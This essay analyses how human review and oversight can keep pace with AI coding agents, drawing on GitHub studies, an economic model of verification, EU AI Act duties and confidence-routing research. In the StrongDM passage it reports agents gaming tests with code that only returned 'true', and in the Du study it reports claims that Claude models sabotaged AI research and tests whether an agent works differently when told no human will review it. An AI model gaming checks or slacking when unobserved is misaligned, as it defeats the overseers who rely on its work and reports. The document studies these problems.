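Careful review takes time for every change, so a team can keep it up only as long as

changes per day × minutes per review ≤ reviewers × minutes each can spare per day

If ten developers each finish two changes a day, and a colleague needs 30 minutes to review each change carefully, the team spends ten hours a day on review, or one hour per developer. If agents raise output tenfold, reviewing the 200 changes takes 100 hours, or ten hours per developer, which is more than a working day. Even if the developers doubled their reviewing to two hours each, they would have to rush their reviews or fall behind.

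| | Minutes per review | Reviewed per day | Left over per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents, one hour each | 30 | 20 of 20 | 0 |
| With agents, two hours each, careful review | 30 | 40 of 200 | 160 |
| With agents, two hours each, everything reviewed | 6 | 200 of 200 | 0 |

After 20 working days, the careful team has 3,200 changes waiting. Ronacher (2026), in *The Final Bottleneck*, points out that many changes in such a queue can never be merged, because the code around them has since changed. The open-source project OpenClaw had more than 2,500 open pull requests when he wrote in February.

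The example probably understates how hard it is for reviewers to keep up. It assumes that agents' changes take no longer to review than a person's, but *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code. It also assumes that the team had time to spare, but Jarmak (2026) observes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that review capacity in large organizations was scarce even before agents arrived.

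### How much more code there is

In its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September (Montoro, 2026, *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*). It also reported that its average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day from July to September as in 2024. Anthropic doesn't define a "contribution" or give the share of this code that reaches production without human edits.

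The share of code attributed to AI depends heavily on what is counted. When Anthropic's chief executive earlier claimed 90%, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the share nearer 50% for merged lines and closer to 90% for all useful code, including scripts that someone runs once.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published a few months before the filing, uses the narrower measure of merged code. It reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines merged in May 2026, and that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024. The filing's figure may not be limited to merged code, so the gap between the two figures doesn't show that output grew more than fivefold in one quarter. Anthropic also thinks the eightfold increase overstates the real gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff,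 the median estimate was that AI had raised their output about fourfold.

Even so, an engineer who spent half an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would need four hours a day to read eight times as much at the same pace, and over 22 hours to read 45 times as much. Anthropic acknowledges that human code review "has become a new bottleneck" and relates this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slow parts of a process limit the speed of the whole. If a change used to take four hours to write and half an hour to review, and agents cut the writing time to nothing, people could finish only nine times as many changes in the same time.

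### What happens to agents' changes on GitHub

Public repositories give a better view of how people handle a large volume of changes. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared agents' and people's pull requests in the same projects. About 71% of the agents' pull requests received a review, a slightly higher share than of people's. Of those reviewed, 58% were reviewed only by other agents, 8% only by people, and the rest by both. A person therefore left a recorded review on only about 30% of the agents' pull requests, which is a minimum because people may also read code without leaving a comment. About a quarter of the human comments on the agents' pull requests were commands to an agent.

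Many agent pull requests are open too briefly for anyone to read much of the code in that time. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that 57.7% of merged agent pull requests were merged within six minutes of being opened. Among those with no review or comment, the figure was 80%. Some developers had presumably read the code while working with the agent, before opening the pull request. For pull requests with a review or comment, the median time to merge was 2.2 hours, most of it probably spent waiting.

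The trend is better than these figures suggest. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that, among public repositories that receive agents' pull requests, the share that merged every one without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026. AI reviewers could account for much of this drop.

Studies disagree about whether people are stricter with agents than with each other. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) found that in one matched group, 63.6% of agents' pull requests got an outside review, compared with 82.7% of people's. The difference remained after adjusting for the size of the change, the presence of tests and the popularity of the project. But *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), which looked at fixes for slow code, found that when nobody else had approved a pull request, maintainers merged 12% of agents' and 61% of people's.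 The people's were usually merged by their own author. In one project, Airbyte, 152 of 162 human pull requests were merged, though other people had approved only 17 of the 162. Merging code without a colleague's approval is thus an old practice, but at least some projects seldom allow it for agents' code.

These studies mostly identify agents by the account that opened the pull request, so they miss code that a person produced with an agent and submitted under their own name. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a case study of a financial-technology startup, asked engineers whether they know when an agent has prepared a pull request from a colleague's account.

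*The 80% Threshold* (2026) cites figures on company teams from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering work. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, and their review time rose by 91%. If review time means the time spent reading each pull request, the total review load nearly quadrupled (1.98 × 1.91 ≈ 3.8). If it means the time from opening to approval, the increase may only reflect a longer queue. In either case, review became harder to keep up with when output roughly doubled.

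### An economic model of the gap

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) extends the problem from code to the whole economy. Its model treats work as a large number of tasks. A task is worth automating if an agent can do it for less than the human wage, and worth verifying if a person can check the result for less than the "verification budget", the most that anyone would pay for the check. The share of tasks worth automating is m_A, and the share worth verifying is m_H. The "verifiable share", s_v, is the share worth both automating and verifying, and the "measurability gap" is m_A − m_H.

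Here is an invented economy of 100 tasks, with Catalini and colleagues' names for the four groups.

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | 35 (safe industrial zone) | 25 (runaway risk zone) |
| Expensive to automate | 15 (human artisan zone) | 25 (pure tacit zone) |

In this economy m_A is 60%, m_H is 50%, the verifiable share is 35% and the gap is 10 percentage points.

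Two formulas drive the prediction that the gap will grow. The cost of automating a task is its complexity divided by the product of computing power and available knowledge, so it falls as companies build data centers. The cost of verifying a task is

wage × time until the truth comes out ÷ the checker's experience

A compiler error appears in milliseconds, but a bad investment may take years to become apparent. Experts can foresee the outcome without waiting for it, but they are expensive. If a senior reviewer works twice as fast as a junior one and earns two and a half times as much, each check by the senior reviewer costs 25% more. Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push companies into using agents for work that nobody can afford to check, since each company keeps the savings and shares the risk with everyone else.

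The size of the runaway risk zone would be a better measure of that danger than the gap. In the table, the gap is 10 points, although 25 of the 100 tasks are cheap to automate and too expensive to check. The gap is smaller because subtracting m_H from m_A also subtracts the 15 tasks that people can verify but agents can't cheaply do. If there were 25 of those, the gap would be zero, but the 25 risky tasks would remain.

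The prediction also depends partly on how verification is defined. In the model, a check that a program can perform, such as a unit test, counts as execution, not verification. Verification then includes only the checks that people alone can do, so human time is bound to be the scarce resource. In practice, though, a company that replaces an hour of reading with a good test has made verification cheaper. Better tests can also reveal errors sooner, which lowers the cost of verification in the formula.

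Catalini and colleagues also assume that unverified agent work adds nothing to useful output and only builds up risk. That is too pessimistic for a reliable agent. If 950 of 1,000 changes are right, a company that checks none of them still gets 950 working changes, along with 50 faults it doesn't know about. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the faults do, so the assumption fits payments and medical records much better than an internal dashboard.

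They also dismiss AI checking as a "tempting shortcut" that produces false confidence because the checker shares the agent's blind spots. Kohli's results support this concern, since nine judges were equivalent to about two independent votes. The critics in Zhang's paper still raised agents' success rates, so shared blind spots reduce the value of AI checking but don't eliminate it.

### Where future reviewers would come from

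People learn to judge work largely by doing it. In the model, reviewers build up experience through years of routine tasks, which agents take over first. Catalini and colleagues call the result the "missing junior loop". A company that stops hiring juniors saves their wages immediately, but the shortage of reviewers appears years later. If a good reviewer takes eight years to train, a company that stopped hiring in 2026 would start to run short in 2034, when its senior staff had more agent work to check than ever. Meanwhile, the senior staff are turning their own knowledge into training data for systems that may replace them.

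Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI* that Catalini and colleagues cite one early sign, a fall of about 16% in employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI. This may mean that fewer people are learning the work, but employers can cut junior hiring for other reasons, and the figure doesn't measure reviewing skill. Dissanayake's experiment with silent defects is more relevant, because participants' success rose with programming skill but not detectably with frequent use of AI agents. The groups were small, so this is only weak evidence that supervising agents doesn't teach what programming teaches.

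The argument's weakest assumption is that juniors must learn by producing ordinary work. Law students practice in mock trials, and Catalini and colleagues themselves expect AI-driven simulations to shorten training. A junior developer could review agents' changes that contain known faults and learn within minutes which faults they had missed, instead of waiting months for a failure in production. The difficulty is paying for this practice. Juniors used to cover part of their training costs with useful work, but an employer who pays for pure practice gets nothing back until later and may lose the trained reviewer to a competitor.

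All of this matters only if companies still need human reviewers in the 2030s. Nobody can be sure they will, but a company that guesses wrong can't quickly replace eight years of experience.

### The case for not reading the code

Some developers think the shortage of reviewers is a reason to stop reviewing code. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026), chief technology officer of the security company StrongDM, describes a team founded in July 2025 whose rules forbid people to write or review its code.

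Early on, the agents passed narrow tests with code that only returned "true", and they could rewrite any test stored beside the code. The team therefore wrote "scenarios", which describe what a user wants to accomplish from start to finish, and often kept them outside the code base. A model judges whether each attempt at a scenario would satisfy the user, and the team tracks the share of attempts that would. To run thousands of scenarios an hour, the team had agents build working imitations of Slack, Jira, Google Docs and other services that its software connects to.

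There is a good case for having people write scenarios instead of reading code. An hour spent reading a change checks one version of the code, which the next change may break, while an hour spent on a good scenario produces a check that agents can repeat on every later version. Reading also isn't very reliable, since Dissanayake's participants left 61% of the silent defects in place. Developers long ago stopped reading most of the machine code that their compilers produce, when programs became too large to write by hand in assembly language.

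The comparison with compilers is the least convincing part, because a compiler translates a language with precisely defined rules, while an agent has to interpret a request in English. Scenarios also cover only what someone thought to describe. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, notes that the team was building software to manage users' permissions, where one would especially expect people to read the code. A flaw that gives a stranger access might never show up in a scenario about ordinary employees, but a person reading the code could notice it.

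The imitation services have a similar weakness. Agents built them largely from public documentation, so an imitation can behave as documented where the real service doesn't. The team reduced this risk by requiring each imitation to work with the popular software libraries that developers use with the real service. McCarthy gives no figures for defects or outages, so his account shows that a team can work this way but not how reliable the resulting software is.

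The approach is also expensive. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day on AI per engineer, which Willison puts at $20,000 a month. At $100 an hour, $1,000 would pay for 20 half-hour human reviews, though the AI budget also covers writing the code. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that the approach overturns the way people assign responsibility for software and that regulation isn't ready for it.

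### Cheaper review, less code or more help

A team that wants to keep people reading code can try to shorten each review, but better displays alone won't shorten it enough. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the new display helped people find errors about 15% faster. That would cut a 30-minute review to roughly 25 minutes, while the ten-person team needs to cut it to six minutes. A formal specification can save far more time, but most of the work that companies give agents doesn't have one.

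The team can also produce less. Ronacher argues that when work arrives faster than people can handle it, the only remedy is to limit how much comes in. The open-source project Pi automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers don't already trust, and sometimes stops accepting pull requests for a while. This suits volunteers, who don't owe anyone a review, but a company that sets such a limit gives up some of the work it bought the agents to do. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped over 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. A limit makes most sense where the extra changes are worth less than the time it takes to review them, which a company can't judge by counting lines of code.

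AI assistance can help reviewers cover more work without slowing the agents. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer now reads each proposed change before it can merge. The company ran it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs that engineers had missed and that led to earlier incidents on claude.ai. Shvartsman reports in *AI Is Now Reviewing AI's Code. That Should Make You Think* that the share of Anthropic's pull requests receiving substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% with AI review.

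Developers still have to check those comments, so an AI reviewer shortens the queue only if people stop reading some of the changes it passes. The ten developers in the example could go back to 30-minute reviews if they left 160 of the 200 daily changes to automated checks. The number of faults that reached their users would then depend heavily on which 40 changes they chose to read.

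## What does a human reviewer add besides catching errors?

Anthropic's Claude Code team has handed most of the error-catching to machines. Wang (2026) explains in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that the team aims to merge most pull requests with at most one person involved, who may be the author. From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share the team had to undo fell by more than 40%. Exactly doubling the merges and cutting that share by exactly 40% would raise the number of undone changes by only 20% (2 × 0.6 = 1.2).

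These figures include only the faults that somebody noticed, and the models may have improved over the same months. But if such results hold up, catching errors will become a weaker reason for having a person read the work. People give several other reasons for keeping a reviewer, some much better than others.

### Whether the work is what someone wanted

An agent can meet every written requirement and still deliver the wrong thing. A company that asks for a report on its competitors may get an accurate one that omits the start-up its board is worried about, because nobody mentioned it in the request. Anthropic's training guide *AI in the PR review loop* recommends that once automated reviewers read every pull request, people should concentrate on whether a change fulfils the plan's purpose and whether its risk is acceptable. Someone also has to decide whether a formal specification matches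 what people meant.

The research group Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own work and graded the output by hand against the standard it expects of its staff. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026).

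Hong (2026) gives the November results for newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six met the staff standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, 17 points above GPT-6.2 Astra, even though the two nearly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. A company choosing between them by the index would have had no reason to expect that gap.

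On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. All of these faults would be hard to detect with a test suite. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, so using them as graders could have hidden some of the gap in quality.

Epoch set its own standard, and a few tasks from one research group can't represent office work in general. The gap may also close soon, because the best average rose by 17 points in about a month, if the two rounds are comparable.

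The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a similar test on freelance projects such as architecture, animation and web apps. Human evaluators compare an agent's work with a paid professional's and judge whether a client would accept the agent's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the test came out. Claude Fable 5, since replaced by newer versions, later reached 15.8%.

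Both tests show that people can find shortcomings that ordinary benchmarks miss, but they don't show that only people can. Once an employer has written down its standard, a better model might apply it. The exception is work meant to satisfy a particular person. If a client dislikes a logo, a more accurate judge can't overrule the client. Better checkers won't remove this reason for human review, but it applies only to the person the work is for. A colleague who reviews the logo first is predicting the client's opinion, and a model might eventually predict it better.

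### Someone to answer for the work

Willison wants a person to answer for code because a computer can't. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) extend this argument in *Position*. They distinguish correctness from accountability, and argue that even if AI verification were perfect, high-stakes work would still need a person who understands it and accepts responsibility for its use.

Real checkers sometimes fail and leave someone with a loss, and that person needs to know who must explain it, put it right or pay for it. This makes the case for a human reviewer stronger than it would be if the work were certain to be right, when it wouldn't be obvious what the reviewer added.

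Courts already hold lawyers responsible in this way. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The lawyer who did the research had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had replied that they were. The other lawyer had signed the filing without reading any of the cases. The judge imposed the fine partly because the lawyers and their firm kept defending the cases after the court questioned them. The judge saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate.

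Responsibility doesn't always require a reviewer, though. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, and no employee had approved the answer. A British Columbia tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages. For a customer who wants compensation, a company that has to pay is at least as useful as an employee who signed off on the answer.

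The better argument for naming a person is that people may check more carefully when a mistake has consequences for them. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected about twice as much wrong advice when they were paid for right answers and got immediate feedback, though they still accepted more than half of the wrong advice.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act legally requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists hiring, credit scoring, medicine and critical areas of education and public administration among the high-risk uses. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally count as high-risk, while one that fixes bugs in a shopping website normally would not.

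The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the duty. Providers, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output;
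- stop it safely.

The provider must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by facial recognition, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum cases.

Except in those identification cases, the article doesn't require a person to approve each output. It ties the amount of oversight to the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a person on the loop with a working stop button may sometimes be enough.

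None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law that came into force on 27 July, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I, which covers products such as machinery and medical devices.

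*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticizes the Act for making the provider responsible for people's awareness of automation bias, although the bias also depends on the system's design and the setting in which people use it. A provider can warn about automation bias in a manual, but a bank may give its staff only 30 seconds to review each loan decision. Article 26 does require organizations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A court might decide that "support" includes enough time, but this isn't explicit in the article.

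Much will depend on how regulators test for compliance. *How to Test for Compliance* describes methods ranging from simple checklists to experiments that measure whether oversight works. Anthropic's setup might have passed a checklist, because its paid testers could read each command and refuse it, but they approved most of the dangerous ones. An experiment with planted errors would have exposed the problem but would have cost far more.

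### When the reviewer only takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person who is nominally in charge of an automated system, but has little control over it, can take the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The title compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots had to fly by hand with unreliable speed readings. They stalled the plane, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots made serious errors, but Elish argues that blaming them draws attention away from the automation that left them poorly prepared to take over.

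Green (2022) makes a related criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. After examining 41 such policies, Green concludes that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies require. The policies can make matters worse, because the promise of a human check makes it easier to justify using a faulty algorithm. Green would require agencies to show that their proposed oversight works before adopting an algorithm.

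The same problem can arise in a software team. In the earlier example of ten developers reviewing 200 changes a day, each developer reviews 20 and has six minutes for each. If 5% of the changes are faulty, each developer receives about one faulty change a day, or 20 in a working month. Even if they caught 39% of these, the rate at which Dissanayake's participants fixed silent defects, each would still approve about 12 faulty changes a month. Holding the developers responsible for those 12 would give the company someone to blame without giving them more time to review.

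The lawyer who signed the filing in *Mata*, by contrast, could have exposed the problem by looking up the cases, which was an ordinary part of the job. Blaming a reviewer is reasonable when the reviewer could have made the check and had the power to act on it. Jarmak therefore advises companies to assign responsibility only where control exists, and warns that some reviews are only advisory, so the work can go ahead even after a reviewer has rejected it.

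However, a person can have useful control without understanding every line. The Claude Code team describes responsibility as "You land it, you own it", where landing a change means merging it. Wang says the team has invested heavily in making mistakes fast and easy to undo, and that the author watches a change after its release. An author can fairly take responsibility for noticing a broken button and reversing the change. But reversing a change can't recover customer data that has already leaked, so someone needs to understand that kind of risk before the release.

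### Who still understands the system

Reviewing a colleague's code also teaches the reviewer how the system works. Wang lists building this shared understanding as the second purpose of code review, alongside finding faults. A person who reads none of the code may lose that understanding, as Ronacher fears, even if the automated reviewer catches every bug.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the Claude Code team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of its code base. This may not be much of a change, since people who work on large programs have long relied on colleagues who know other parts. It would be more serious if no one on the team understood a particular part, because during an outage the team would depend on an agent's explanation of agent-written code and couldn't tell whether the explanation was right.

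Reading every change takes a lot of time, and a team could maintain its understanding of the system in other ways. It could have one person study each important part, or hold regular sessions in which people explain how the system works. The need for understanding is therefore a good reason to have people read some code, but not to make every change wait for their approval.

Liu and colleagues propose recording what reviewers learn in "Knowledge Objects" that others can use. Each one contains a claim, its evidence, its limits and the name of whoever checked it. In their example, an engineer called Alice confirms that a common way of managing database connections causes problems on busy web services. Six weeks later, her colleague Bob finds an exception and adds it to the record. If 99 other developers face the same question, they can use Alice's work instead of repeating it.

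This could make a careful review useful well beyond the single decision it supports. But Liu and colleagues offer only an argument, and they leave it to future pilots to test whether such records reduce errors. A record could also make developers overconfident if they saw Alice's name but didn't read the stated limits, or if the software had changed since she checked it.

### Does an agent work differently if a person will check?

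A person who expects an inspection may take more care, so announcing a human review might improve an agent's work before the reviewer sees it. *Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?* (Du, 2026) provides some evidence on this, although Du began the study because users claimed in late November 2026 that Claude models were sabotaging AI research. Du gave Claude Code the same tasks each time and changed only what the prompt said about how people would use the code.

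Du first compared three prompts. One contained only the task, another added that the code would become training data for a new model, and the third also said that no human would review it. A later version of the study added a fourth prompt, which included the training-data statement and promised that a staff engineer "reviews every line and signs off by name." *Don't ask your coding agent if it worked* (Zafar, 2026) describes the results of the expanded study, which covered 855 sessions.

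In one task, the agent rewrote code for graphics chips to make it faster. The new code passed only if it compiled, gave the right results on fresh random inputs and ran faster than the original. In the other task, the agent had to find and fix a bug that Du had planted in a script for training a small language model. Du then ran the repaired script to see whether the model learned as well as it did with a bug-free one. The agent's own account of its work did not affect the scoring.

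| What Du measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Graphics code that passed, with a 60-minute limit | About nine in ten under every prompt |
| Time on graphics code when told nobody would review it | 25% longer than with the plain task |
| Model turns on graphics code when told nobody would review it | 22% more than with the plain task |
| Time on graphics code when promised line-by-line review | Slightly shorter, but not a statistically significant difference |
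| Planted bugs fixed | All 162 |

Promising a human review therefore made no detectable difference to whether the work passed. In the larger rerun, the difference between telling the agent nobody would check and giving it the plain task was also inconclusive, and smaller than in an earlier run. The earlier run's pass rate was 25% lower when the agent was told nobody would check, but its 20-minute limit affected the prompts unevenly.

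The extra time is harder to interpret. Du suggests that the agent may have spent it checking its work, which would mean it took more care when no human would review the code. But the prompt that ruled out human review also included a statement that the code would become training data, so a comparison with the plain task can't show which statement caused the delay.

The tasks also left little room for a promised review to help, because the agent fixed every planted bug and about 90% of its graphics code passed under every prompt. The scoring didn't cover qualities that a program can't easily measure, such as whether the code was readable or the agent's report was honest. A promise of review might affect those qualities more, particularly if developers had trained the agent with feedback from reviewers who cared about them.

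## Which work should be sent to a human?

A team that has time to read 40 of its 200 daily changes has to decide which 40. One way is to compare what a review costs with what it can be expected to save. An item is worth reviewing when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the item is still wrong after the automated checks, d is the chance that the reviewer notices, L is the loss that catching the mistake would avoid, and c is the cost of the review.

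Suppose that 0.5% of an agent's changes are still wrong after the automated checks, and that a half-hour review costs $50.

| Loss avoided (L) | Chance that the reviewer notices (d) | Expected saving | Worth $50? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 80% | $40 | No |
| $100,000 | 80% | $400 | Yes |
| $100,000 | 13.6% | $68 | Barely |

The last row sets d to the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers blocked. With such an inattentive reviewer, even a $100,000 risk is hardly worth reviewing, because the net gain is only $18. A slower review that cost $150 but raised d to 80% would have a net gain of $250.

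L covers only the loss that the review prevents, so it is easy to overstate. If a fault would show up within an hour and the team could reverse the change, catching it in review prevents at most an hour of damage. If the reviewer sees a payment only after it has gone out, L may be close to zero, however large the payment was. The cost c should also include the work that reviewers create by rejecting correct output.

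When more items pass the test than people have time to review, the team can rank them by p × d × L ÷ c and start at the top. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose a similar score for AI answers. It multiplies the chance that an answer is wrong by how readily someone could fix it and how much harm it would do, then divides by the cost of review. They tested the score on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong, with capacity to review 144. When they ranked answers by the chance of error alone, almost all of the 144 selected were wrong, but only about 43 could be corrected directly from the source. Ranking by the full score raised that number to about 102.

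When Park and colleagues weighted the remaining errors by severity, however, the full score left more harm behind than the simpler ranking, because it gave low priority to some serious errors that were hard to fix. Their main measure gave no credit for stopping a wrong answer that the reviewer couldn't repair. But a reviewer who can't fix a dangerous medical answer can still keep it from reaching a patient, so L should include the benefit of blocking bad work.

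### Five ways to choose

A team rarely knows p, d and L for each item, so it has to select work by some sign that it can see.

| How the team chooses | What has to be true | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's confidence | Wrong work gets lower confidence, and people judge that work better than the AI does | Confident mistakes reach nobody |
| Disagreement between checkers | Wrong work divides the checkers | A shared mistake looks like agreement |
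| Stakes and reversibility | Someone can tell in advance how much harm an error would do | A change that looks minor has serious effects |
| Fixed points, such as the plan | The mistake is already visible at that point | The agent goes wrong later |
| At random | The auditor can recognize a fault | Most faults fall outside the sample |

### Sending people what the AI is unsure about

The most encouraging test of confidence routing comes from Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), an AI model and people recruited online judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The AI researched each sentence 50 times with a search engine, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that reached the most common verdict. When that share was 62% or less, the people's majority verdict replaced the AI's.

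| Who judged the sentences | Right verdicts |
|---|---|
| People alone (majority vote) | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people deciding the 280 least certain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

Routing helped because people judged 71% of those 280 sentences correctly, while the AI judged 61% correctly. Showing people search results and quotations helped them when the AI's verdict was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did worse on the sentences it had misjudged. In a later round with more practiced raters, the search results and quotations made no detectable difference, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered accuracy.

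These percentages imply that the AI made about 236 mistakes, but only about 111 were among the 280 sentences sent to people. The other 125 or so were in sentences the AI was more confident about, so nobody would have checked them. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% cutoff using results from the same sentences, which probably makes it look slightly better than it is, and they needed several raters per sentence.

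Two later studies on more varied tasks found almost no gain. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, combined people's answers with those of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions that ranged from graduate science to spotting deception. Routing raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%, because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. The questions where it was least confident were indeed hard, but they were even harder for people without assistance, who got 28.4% right compared with the model's 37.7%.

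In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) compared Claude Sonnet with groups of three people on 3,957 items, including unsafe plans by agents and attempts at deception. Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3% and the groups on 62.5%. They often erred on different items, so a perfect router, which always picked whichever judge was right, would have scored 78.0%. The researchers tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and other settings. Even when they chose the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, routing scored on average 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two judges alone.

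People could have helped on some items, but the confidence scores didn't identify which ones. People's errors correlated less with a model's (0.41) than Claude Sonnet's did with Gemini's (0.60), so a person is a more independent second check than another model. People lost some of this advantage when they saw three candidate answers from Claude. Their accuracy on the items that Claude had got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The participants were online workers, and a specialist reviewing familiar work might do better.

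Confidence routing looks even less promising for coding agents. The assessors that Kaddour and colleagues tested were confident about most of the patches that failed.

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested a related design in breast screening. About 106,000 women were randomly assigned either to standard screening, where two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening where an AI system scored each mammogram for risk. In the AI group, two radiologists read the highest-risk mammograms and one read the rest. According to results published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025, the AI group needed 44% fewer readings, and its radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, with almost the same rate of false alarms. A follow-up in *The Lancet* found that cancers diagnosed between screenings, which include those that radiologists had missed, were no more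 common in the AI group. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so it's unclear how much of the benefit came from routing mammograms by risk. A radiologist also still read every mammogram, which is more human review than most proposals for supervising agents would allow.

### Disagreement, and rules with guarantees

Sending humans the cases where models disagree avoids relying on one model's opinion of itself, but letting the models discuss their answers can remove useful disagreement. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, had three models from different companies debate multiple-choice questions over four rounds. The models ended up unanimous on 4,020 of the 4,158 test questions, and 586 of those unanimous answers were wrong. They had initially disagreed on 469 of those 586 questions. This is another reason to keep checkers from seeing each other's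 verdicts.

The researchers then added a rule based on conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases to decide how many possible answers to keep. Each model gives every possible answer a probability, and the system averages these across the models. It then scores each of n practice questions with known answers as 1 minus the average probability given to the right answer. For a 95% guarantee, it sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 practice questions, that is the 95th score.

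If the 95th score is 0.8, the system keeps every answer with a probability of at least 20%. Suppose the models give answer A 70% and answer B 25%. Both stay on the list, so the question goes to a person. If A gets 90% and no other answer reaches 20%, the system acts on A.

In the final round, this rule would have sent people 82% of the unanimous wrong answers and 32% of the unanimous right ones. The error rate among the unanimous answers the system kept would have dropped from about 15% to 4%. People would have had to answer about 1,600 questions. Results varied by subject. In a version that could stop the debate early, the system settled only 6% of law questions without a person. In mathematics, the rule flagged only 4 of the 35 unanimous wrong answers, because the models were confident in their wrong answers.

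A far simpler rule, which escalated whenever the top answer had a probability below 95%, did about as well. It caught 79% of the unanimous wrong answers and sent 27% of the right ones to people. The conformal method adds a guarantee that the right answer will be on the list at least 95% of the time, averaged over questions like the practice ones. This doesn't mean the system will be right in 95% of the cases where it acts alone, and the guarantee doesn't hold if the agent starts receiving a different kind of task. Most work by agents also has no short list of possible answers, a problem Wang and colleagues leave for later.

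*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) more directly addresses the operator's question of whether the current answer is right. Its method finds the most similar past cases, uses them to calculate a cautious lower bound on the chance that the answer is right, and acts only if the bound is above the operator's threshold. The guarantee holds only if those cases resemble the current one in the ways that matter. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) offers guarantees on how often a model's judgments agree with people's, but cautions that such agreement does not prove the judgments correct.

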